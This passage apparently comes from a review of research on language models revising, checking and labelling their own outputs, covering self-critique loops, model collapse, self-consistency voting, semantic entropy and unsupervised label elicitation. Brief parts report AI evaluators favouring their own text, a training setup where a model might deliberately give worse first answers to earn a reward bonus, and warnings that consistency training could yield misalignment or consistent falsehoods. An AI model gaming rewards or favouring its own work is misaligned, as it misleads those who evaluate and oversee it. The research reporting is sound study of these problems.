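A follow-up study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), makes it more plausible that the new inferences matter. It used the same language but also tested beliefs against rules of probability, such as the rule that the probability of two sentences together should not depend on their order. Self-training reduced violations of this rule too. Betz and Richardson then gave the models a new sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When the loop continued with this sentence in a fifth of the prompts, the models came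 to believe it and adjusted their other beliefs roughly as probability theory requires. When the models instead trained on the sentence and their old beliefs without writing anything new, the measures of contradiction more than quadrupled.

### Attempts in natural language

Betz and Richardson leave open whether ordinary chatbots contradict themselves for the same reason and whether a similar loop would help them. But *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a plain-language account by their research group, DebateLab@KIT, presents the diagnosis as confirmed for large language models, although the experiments confirm it only for the toy models.

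*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) tests a related method on English text with Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model writes a claim, then other claims that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program finds the most probable way to label the claims true or false without a contradiction, and the model trains on the result.

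Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Paris lies north of Warsaw", 0.3 to the implied claim "Warsaw lies south of Paris", and 0.8 to the contradictory claim "Warsaw lies north of Paris". If the first claim is true, the second must be true and the third false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the first is false, the best labelling makes the second false and the third true, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore rejects the first claim, even though the model assigned it a probability above 0.5.

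This training raised the model's accuracy on a set of true and false claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. The share of contradictory pairs in which it accepted both claims fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But training only on the original claims, without any implications or contradictions, raised accuracy to 80.0% and lowered the share of contradictory pairs accepted to 20.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on reasoning about consequences. The remaining difference in accuracy is small compared with the variation between runs. Akyürek and colleagues also warn that the method could preserve false beliefs, and that people could use it to train models on consistent falsehoods.

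Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when such methods should make a model more accurate. They define the coherence of a list of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability,

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

so a list is coherent if the model finds each answer predictable from the ones before it. They prove a worst-case lower bound on accuracy for methods that combine some correct answers with a preference for coherence. The bound improves as the model's initial probabilities get closer to those of the process that generates correct answers. Coherence can thus help a model that already has a good picture of a subject, but the theorem promises little to a model that does not.

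Qiu and colleagues also had a model with about a billion weights repeatedly answer school mathematics problems while some of its other answers were in the context. In the best of four settings, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems not used in those rounds. In earlier trials, the answers had sometimes narrowed to a set that was highly coherent but often wrong. Generating half of the new answers from the original context made this less common.

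### When training on generated text degrades a model

Narrowing can be much worse when a model trains repeatedly on generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate use of such text causes irreversible defects, which they call model collapse, as rare kinds of content disappear from the models' output.

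Chance alone can start the process. If an idea appears in one text out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the idea is unlikely to write about it, so the next sample will probably lack it too. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines as total collapse, the model always produces the same token.

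In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), collapse no longer occurred when generated texts accumulated alongside the original ones instead of replacing them. Researchers still disagree about how far keeping the original texts protects a model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without a collapse, accumulated generated text can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes work that found regularly adding new real data to be a stronger safeguard. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), an overview, treats collapse as inevitable without real data and emphasises that the share of real data must stay high enough. Some of the disagreement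 may arise because researchers use "model collapse" for different things.

After their initial training, Betz and Richardson's models learned only from their own sentences, yet they remained informative for 600 rounds. This success may still involve the same kind of narrowing as model collapse. A model that drops a view held by one author in 25 loses rare content, but it may also lose a contradiction and so score better on Betz and Richardson's measure. Mixing the original texts back in could preserve the minority view, but it would also bring back the disagreement, since models that continued to train on those texts stayed inconsistent.

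### Truth and values in the simulation

The simulation cannot show whether the loop brings a model closer to the truth, because no ranking in the simulated societies is correct. If someone swapped the words for "taller" and "shorter" in every text, each author's beliefs would be reversed, but the loop would work just as well and produce an equally consistent ranking. The "new evidence" in the follow-up study could have been any sentence that contradicted the authors' shared beliefs. Betz and Richardson suggest adding a correct ranking to the simulation to test whether models approach it.

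The two words could also mean "morally better" and "morally worse". A model that learned from people with conflicting values might then settle on a consistent moral ranking, but nothing in the loop would make that ranking a good one. With the three authors, giving up any one of the majority views removes the contradiction and leaves one author's complete ranking. Which author's ranking remains could depend on small differences in the model's initial beliefs and on which texts it happened to write. A person who follows Rawls's method can ask why one action is worse than another and test the answer against her principles, but the artificial language cannot express reasons.

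## Experiments in which a model criticises and revises its own answers

Betz and Richardson's toy models became more consistent without reading any criticism of what they had written. Since 2022, researchers have also tried a more direct method, in which a full-sized chatbot criticises its answer and then writes a new one. Many of these experiments use questions with known answers, so they measure accuracy rather than coherence.

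### The same prompts with opposite results

The method takes three prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reproduce an example with GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT:

1. Draft. The user asks how much Christina will spend on gift bags at $2 each. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The model subtracts the four absent friends, multiplies the remaining 12 by 0.75, and answers $18.
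2. Critique. The user tells the model to review its answer and find problems with it. The model writes that it made a mistake, calculates that three-quarters of 16 is 12 bags, and arrives at $24.
3. Revision. The user tells the model to improve its answer on the basis of the problems it found. It repeats $24, which is correct.

In its draft, the model counted the absent guests twice. Its critique did not mention this mistake and instead the model blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was given in the question. It still reached the right answer, perhaps just because it did the sum again.

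With the same prompts, the model also changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In this problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the user told it to find problems with its answer, it again worked out that Terry spends $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. Whether its draft was right or wrong, the model had no outside signal and received the same instruction, which implied that there was a problem to find.

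### Early gains

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic made a chatbot less harmful by having a model criticise and revise its own answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the plan.

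The model revised its answer to each of about 183,000 requests four times. Each round used one principle drawn at random from a short constitution of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the requests and the revised answers, without the critiques, so the revised answers affected later behaviour through the weights. To keep the model useful, they mixed in helpful answers to ordinary requests.

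A scoring model trained on human judgements rated the answers less harmful after each revision, but also less helpful. People who compared the fine-tuned model with the original helpful one also found it less harmful but less helpful. The critiques may have contributed little to these changes. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did almost as well. The critiques from the largest model, which had 52 billion weights, were often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept them partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably show why a model changed its answer.

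These requests raise moral questions, for which there is no list of correct answers. Nobody else judged the model's drafts, but it applied principles written by people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can bring its answers closer to a given standard. It does not test whether a model can find a good standard or notice a fault in a bad one.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, ran the loop on seven tasks without any training. If M is the model, x the task, yₜ the current answer and fₜ the model's feedback on it, the loop is

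y₀ = M(x)

fₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

with separate instructions and examples for each step. The model reads all its earlier answers and feedback before it writes a new answer, and it stops after at most four rounds.

Madaan and colleagues found large gains on open-ended tasks when GPT-4 revised its own answers. In conversation, its revised reply was preferred 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4%. When it had to use 20 to 30 given words in a text, its score for including them rose from 15% to 45%. The share of computer programs it made more efficient rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its mathematics answers. Mathematics accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its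 answer was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. For improving programs, the scores were much closer, at 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%. Specific feedback clearly helped with the first task, but most of the score on the second did not depend on it.

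### How the gains shrank

Huang and colleagues suspected that some published gains came from outside help, because earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once it was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change an answer, two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy to 74.7% on mathematics and 41.8% on the common-sense questions. On mathematics, GPT-4 also fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

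A stopping rule that uses the correct answer makes random guessing look like self-correction. Each common-sense question had five options. If GPT-3.5 had responded to each rejection by picking at random among the options it had not yet tried, it would have corrected a quarter of its initially wrong answers in the first round and another quarter in the second. Its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, only slightly below the 89.7% it actually reached.

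The drop to 41.8% also has a cause specific to multiple-choice tests. Their wrong options are meant to look plausible, so an instruction to find problems can push a model towards one of them. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. After reviewing its answer, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords and switched to the wrong option, "competition".

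The wording of the request matters too. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its mathematics answers, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2's accuracy fell much further with the same wording. None of the three wordings they tried improved either model's accuracy on either set of questions. Later models have had much more training in reasoning, but these 2023 results showed that the critique step could substantially reduce accuracy.

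Some gains also came from a weak first prompt. In the task with 20 to 30 given words, Madaan and colleagues did not clearly tell the model in the first prompt to use all of them, but in the feedback prompt they asked which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt. The first drafts then scored 81.8%, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after revision. Revising these new drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

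In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked experiments across the field for two problems. They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses information that would not be available in practice, such as the correct answer, and unfair if the first draft could easily have been better. One of their examples of an unrealistic experiment tested Reflexion, a method in which a model stores lessons from failed attempts. The feedback in that experiment came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Their examples of unfair experiments include those in *Self-Refine*, where some first prompts contained wrong instructions or examples, and *Constitutional AI*, where the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer.

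The objection to *Constitutional AI* is right that the experiment does not rule out that a single prompt asking for harmless answers would have worked as well as the revisions. But Bai and colleagues wanted better training examples from a model that initially complied with harmful requests, and a weak first draft does not make the revised examples any worse.

Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. They also found that revision works well with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. A search engine can help too, but a fair test would also let the model use it for the first draft.

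Revising an answer takes several calls to the model, so even a real improvement may not justify the extra computation. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's mathematics, the copies got 83.0% of problems right using nine answers per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

### When revision raises accuracy

The effect of revision on accuracy depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the probability that the model keeps a right answer, and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. After revision, the right answers consist of those it kept, ac, and those it repaired, (1 − a)r, so

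final accuracy = ac + (1 − a)r

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right (a = 0.70). When it revises, it keeps 90% of its right answers (c = 0.90) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (r = 0.20). It loses 7 right answers and gains 6, so its score falls to 69. The score falls even though the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

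Revision helps when the repairs outnumber the losses, that is, when (1 − a)r > a(1 − c). Rearranged, the condition is

a < r / (1 − c + r)

For this model, the right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. On harder questions, where it got only 50% of its first answers right, revision would raise its accuracy to 55%. On easier questions, where it got 95% right, it would have to keep about 99% of its right answers to avoid losing accuracy. A second round wouldn't help the original model either. If c and r stayed the same, repeated revision would bring its accuracy ever closer to 67%, whatever accuracy it started with.

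A stopping rule that reveals the answer has such a large effect because it protects every right answer. This sets c = 1 in the formula, so the same model would reach 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76. Its accuracy would rise by six percentage points instead of falling by one, without any improvement in its judgement.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both probabilities in 11 models. They prompted each revision by asking the question again, so any gain might come from a second attempt rather than a critique. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, from which c and r can be calculated by division.

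| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights), school mathematics | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights), yes-or-no questions | 65.5% | 93.9% | 41.5% | 75.9% | Yang and colleagues |
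| Gemini 1.5 Flash, harder mathematics | 52.6% | 70.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% | Kumar and colleagues |

GPT-4 Turbo kept almost 97% of its right answers but still lost accuracy, because it had so few wrong ones to correct. On school mathematics, seven of the 11 models improved when asked again, but only Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters improved by more than three points.

A prompt that makes a model more critical tends to raise r and lower c. When Yang and colleagues told the small Llama 3 to look for errors in its mathematics, the share of wrong answers it repaired rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, its final accuracy would be about 69%, two points below its initial accuracy. A prompt that encouraged confidence in the first answer lowered r and raised c, and would give about 76%, still less than the 78% from asking again. Making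 a model more or less willing to revise in general exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, so to do better it has to tell right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

A model can fail to correct its answer because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one condition, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not its own reply must have had the knowledge to correct the error.

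Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. If it succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning. The errors ranged from trivial sums to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

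Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word comes from the user or the software rather than the model, so it is a small outside signal, although it does not identify the error. All of Tsui's questions also contain an error, so there is always something to correct when "Wait" appears. The tests measure how often a model repairs a wrong answer, but not how often it would abandon a right one if software added "Wait" to everything it wrote.

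The likely cause is the training data. In ordinary fine-tuning collections, at least half of the example answers contain no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about mathematics, but the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction.

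Tsui also found that two small models represent an error in their own reply differently from the same error in the user's message. He averaged the difference in internal activity between the two conditions. Shifting the activity towards the user condition made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The conditions differed only in whether the text came before or after the start of the model's turn, so the result does not show that the models recognise their own writing, and Tsui limits his claim to the text's role in the conversation. A model may simply treat an unfinished reply as something to continue and a user's message as something to answer.

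The 64.5% figure is a poor measure of how often models overlook real mistakes, because Tsui inserted the errors. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could therefore have caught at least that share in their own answers, but they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest wherever they appeared.

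A model can also overrate its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this bias was. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the bias grew during repeated revision, even as the text became more fluent. Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

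Such a bias weakens a critique and can also distort the experiment that tests it. Madaan and colleagues relied partly on GPT-4 to choose between first and revised answers. They compared its choices with people's and found 68% to 82% agreement on three tasks. This agreement is high enough to support findings of large differences in preference, but small differences could reflect GPT-4's bias.

### Revising answers to open-ended and moral questions

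Huang and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging whether an answer is inappropriate than whether a chain of reasoning is correct. If so, revision should work better on moral questions than on mathematics. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested three small open models on social stereotypes and toxic language.

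The questions about stereotypes don't give enough information to answer, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and any answer that picks out a social group is biased. Mistral-7B answered 58.6% of the questions about age correctly. This rose to 87.0% after five rounds with an instruction to avoid bias, and to 99.3% when the model also wrote out its reasoning. Feedback from a larger model raised it to 98.8% without written reasoning. The instruction supplies the standard, so Kamoi and colleagues' concern about weak first prompts applies here too. These questions also have an answer key, unlike most moral questions.

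In a second test, Liu and colleagues showed a model two of its own continuations of a text from different rounds of revision and asked which was less toxic. If the model had improved its text by recognising what was wrong with it, it should have chosen the less toxic version at least as often as it had produced one. Mistral-7B chose it less often than that with every method of revision, so it could make a text less toxic without reliably recognising the improvement.

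The test may partly explain this, because the average toxicity score was only about 0.05 before revision, so many pairs of texts probably differed very little. But the result fits a simpler explanation of the improvement, that an instruction to be harmless makes the model write more blandly whatever its first draft contained. If so, the revised text is better, but the revision does not meet one of the four requirements for self-reflection, that it depend on an assessment of the draft.

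*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task and compared the kinds of failure before and after they reflected. A model that had understood its mistake should avoid repeating it, even if it made a different one. This comparison is more informative than the overall success rate, because a new attempt can succeed by luck. The study reports systematic failures in the models' reflection.

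The quantities c and r have no clear meaning for a question with no answer key and no agreed standard. Suppose a user asks whether he should report a friend who cheats on benefits, and the model changes its advice after a critique. Researchers could count the change as a repair only if they knew which advice was right. They can ask people which answer they prefer, as Madaan and colleagues did, but people may prefer an answer because it is tactful or agrees with them.

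### Training a model to revise

If prompting alone doesn't make a model good at revision, training might. An obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on cases where it corrected a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before the fine-tuning, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%, a drop of 11.2 points. Afterwards, the drop was 14.2 points, because the examples had taught the model to change answers but not when to keep them.

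Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this, but the model then rarely changed its answers, and its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points between the attempts. A related method, which paired wrong answers with right ones, raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When the researchers added pairs of right answers, the model stopped correcting altogether.

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for these failures. First, the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones, and its ability to correct the old mistakes did not carry over to the new ones. Second, the model could do well in training by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it with little or no change.

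The alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model makes two attempts at each problem, so it always practises on its own current mistakes. In the first stage, training rewards a correct second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, which prevents the model from improving only its first answer. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. Without the reward for the first attempt, a model might learn to start with a bad answer to earn the bonus.

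In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. It is then told that there might be an error, but not whether there is one. On its second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, multiplies to get 24, and correctly gives the remainder as 3.

Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before this training but raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The 15.6-point gain that Kumar and colleagues emphasise is the difference between these two figures, not the improvement from revision alone. On programming problems, the corresponding difference was 9.1 points. The trained model needs no outside feedback to revise its answers, but its training relied on a program that compared every answer with the correct one. The method can't be applied in the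 same way to moral questions, for which no such program exists.

Yang and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning than Kumar and colleagues. They gave models a question with a right or wrong first answer and trained them to produce the right final answer. These models kept a larger share of right answers and corrected a larger share of wrong ones than models given ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. The results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always fail as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the two teams used different models and tests.

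Unlike SCoRe, which rewards the answers, another reinforcement learning method rewards the reflection. When a model fails a task, it writes a comment on what went wrong and tries again with the comment in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the words of the comment more likely, but not those of the answer. The model thus learns to write comments that help it, without anyone having to define a good comment.

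The method produced improvements of up to 34.7% in writing mathematical equations and up to 18.1% in calling software functions correctly. Some trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights outperformed models from the same family that were ten times larger. The method requires an outside signal of whether each attempt succeeded, but not a worked solution. That signal determines when the model reflects and which reflections training rewards. Because the model reflects only after a failure, it never has to decide whether a right answer needs changing.

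A comment that works out the solution would earn a reward for usefulness even if it misdescribed the original mistake, as GPT-3.5's critique did in the gift-bag example. These experiments therefore show that training can make reflective text more useful for a task, but not that it makes the text a more accurate account of what the model did.

### Reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They often reach an answer and then continue with phrases such as "Wait, let me check that", so they can criticise and revise their work within a single response, without a second prompt. They get no outside feedback while they do this, although their training commonly rewards answers that match a known solution.

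On Tsui's test, reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in a user's message. After an error was inserted, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, reached the right answer in 90.8% of cases, compared with 56.7% for the related model DeepSeek-V3. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90.2%. Most of the difference on this test therefore seems to come from the habit of checking rather than from greater knowledge.

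Reasoning models may rarely correct their own answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reasoning of eight models on mathematics problems and marked every point where a candidate answer appeared. It calls a reflection confirmatory if the model keeps the same answer, right or wrong, and corrective if the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The accuracy of the final answer depended strongly on whether the first candidate was correct, and much less on later reflection.

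The models also reflected at the wrong times. They produced more candidates on easy problems, where the first one appeared early, and fewer on hard problems, where checking would have been more valuable. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an extreme case where the correct answer is 49 and the model confirms its result repeatedly until it is stuck in a loop. Each confirmation makes the next one more likely to begin with the same word.

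These findings are compatible with Tsui's. An inserted error can be easy for a model to spot because the model would not have made it, whereas the model has just found its own wrong answer plausible. Reflection may also correct errors before the model reaches its first answer. *First Try Matters* counts such an answer as a correct first candidate, so its comparison does not include the earlier correction.

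When a model confirms its own answer in a chain of thought, the confirmation is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 70% of a model's first answers are right, and it confirms 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the confirmed answers are then right (0.665 / (0.665 + 0.24)), only three points more than before the check. All of the evidence here comes from problems with definite answers, mostly in mathematics, and it does not show how often reasoning models change a moral judgement on reflection or whether the new judgement is better.

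## Experiments on agreement among a model's own answers

When a model checks an answer in its chain of thought, it has already read that answer and is therefore more likely to confirm it. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same question several times in separate contexts and having a program, rather than the model, compare the answers. But developers also use the results to choose which of the model's texts to train it on, and in that case what the model wrote affects its later behaviour.

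### Taking a vote

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, and kept the most frequent final answer. They called this method self-consistency.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p each time. A vote among five independent samples succeeds if at least three of them are right, which has the probability

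10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. For p = 0.4, it is 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more common, whether it is right or wrong.

A model's average score doesn't determine whether majority voting will raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 30% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 60%. With a majority vote over five of its answers to each question, it gets 99% of the easy questions right but only 16% of the hard ones, and its average falls to about 58%.

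Voting works better when the wrong answers vary. On a mathematics problem, a model might reach the right number 40% of the time and spread its mistakes over a dozen other numbers, so the right number wins the vote. This may be one reason voting raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics but only from 85.2% to 88.7% on multiple-choice science questions, although PaLM had less room to improve on the science questions. A smaller model that was close to guessing whether a coin ended up heads or tails stayed at about 50% with voting.

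Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers to which PaLM assigned a higher probability. This made almost no difference (accuracy on school mathematics was 74.1% with weighting and 74.4% without), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The repetition of an answer was therefore a better indicator of its correctness than the model's probability for a single solution.

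### Spotting invented facts

Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters. Sentences are harder to match, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning and use disagreement between the groups as a warning sign of confabulations, which are false claims that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. When they asked a model which protein the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

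Their method samples ten answers to a question. Another model then judges whether one answer implies another and the other way round, and if so, the two answers go into the same group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, a simple version of semantic entropy is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.30. The result depends on the grouping, which can be wrong. When one model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the method wrongly treated the difference in detail as uncertainty.

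To test semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would look more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and semantic entropy averaged 79.0% across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They also showed each model its sampled answers, along with solved examples, and asked whether its main answer was true. The models' own judgement averaged only 69.8%, so the spread of a model's answers was a better guide to its mistakes. This advantage may have shrunk as models have grown, because larger models seemed to judge their answers better.

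Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. If all ten answers repeat the same misconception, their entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or cases where training has taught a model to mislead. Low entropy shows only that the model isn't choosing its answer at random, so *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, goes too far when it interprets low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding.

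Later variants of the method also miss errors that all the samples share. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version for single claims that sorts 25 samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 support a false claim, the score is again 0. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with less computation, but it cannot detect these shared errors either.

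### The same values in different words

Questions about values often have no agreed correct answer, but researchers can still measure whether a model answers them consistently. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked GPT-4o and several open models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across different wordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

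Moore and colleagues found that the models were fairly consistent on all four comparisons, which earlier research had not led them to expect. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving in the United States, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Base models, which are trained on a large text collection but not trained further as assistants, were more consistent than fine-tuned models and about equally consistent on every topic. Fine-tuned models, like the 165 people in the study, were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

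Differing answers are stronger evidence of inconsistency in some of the four comparisons than in others. If a model supports legal euthanasia in English and opposes it in German, at least one answer misrepresents whatever view it has. But a thoughtful person could support euthanasia for dying adults and oppose it for people with depression, so different answers to related questions aren't necessarily contradictory.

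### Agreement in place of human labels

Developers usually fine-tune models with labels from people, who mark answers as right or wrong or choose the better of two. But people can't supply reliable labels for every task. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can judge advice on designing an experiment until the experiment is over. Its research agenda therefore includes consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching outputs or teaches it to give them, and needs few or no labels. AISI also warns that some of these methods could lead to misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

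Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a base model label its own training examples. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that the model finds predictable from one another and that don't contradict one another. If xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and D the whole labelled set, the score is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

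where P is the base model's probability, I(D) counts contradictory pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

In a simplified version of the paper's own illustration, the model labels four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic only rules out accepting both claims in a pair, so a labelling that favours lying and cheating is as consistent as one that favours honesty and correct code. The model's predictions determine which labelling is chosen, and they favour the second because the base model was trained on a great deal of human writing.

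Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. The model gives each new example the label it finds most probable, and the program resolves any contradictions this causes. The program keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with bad initial labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

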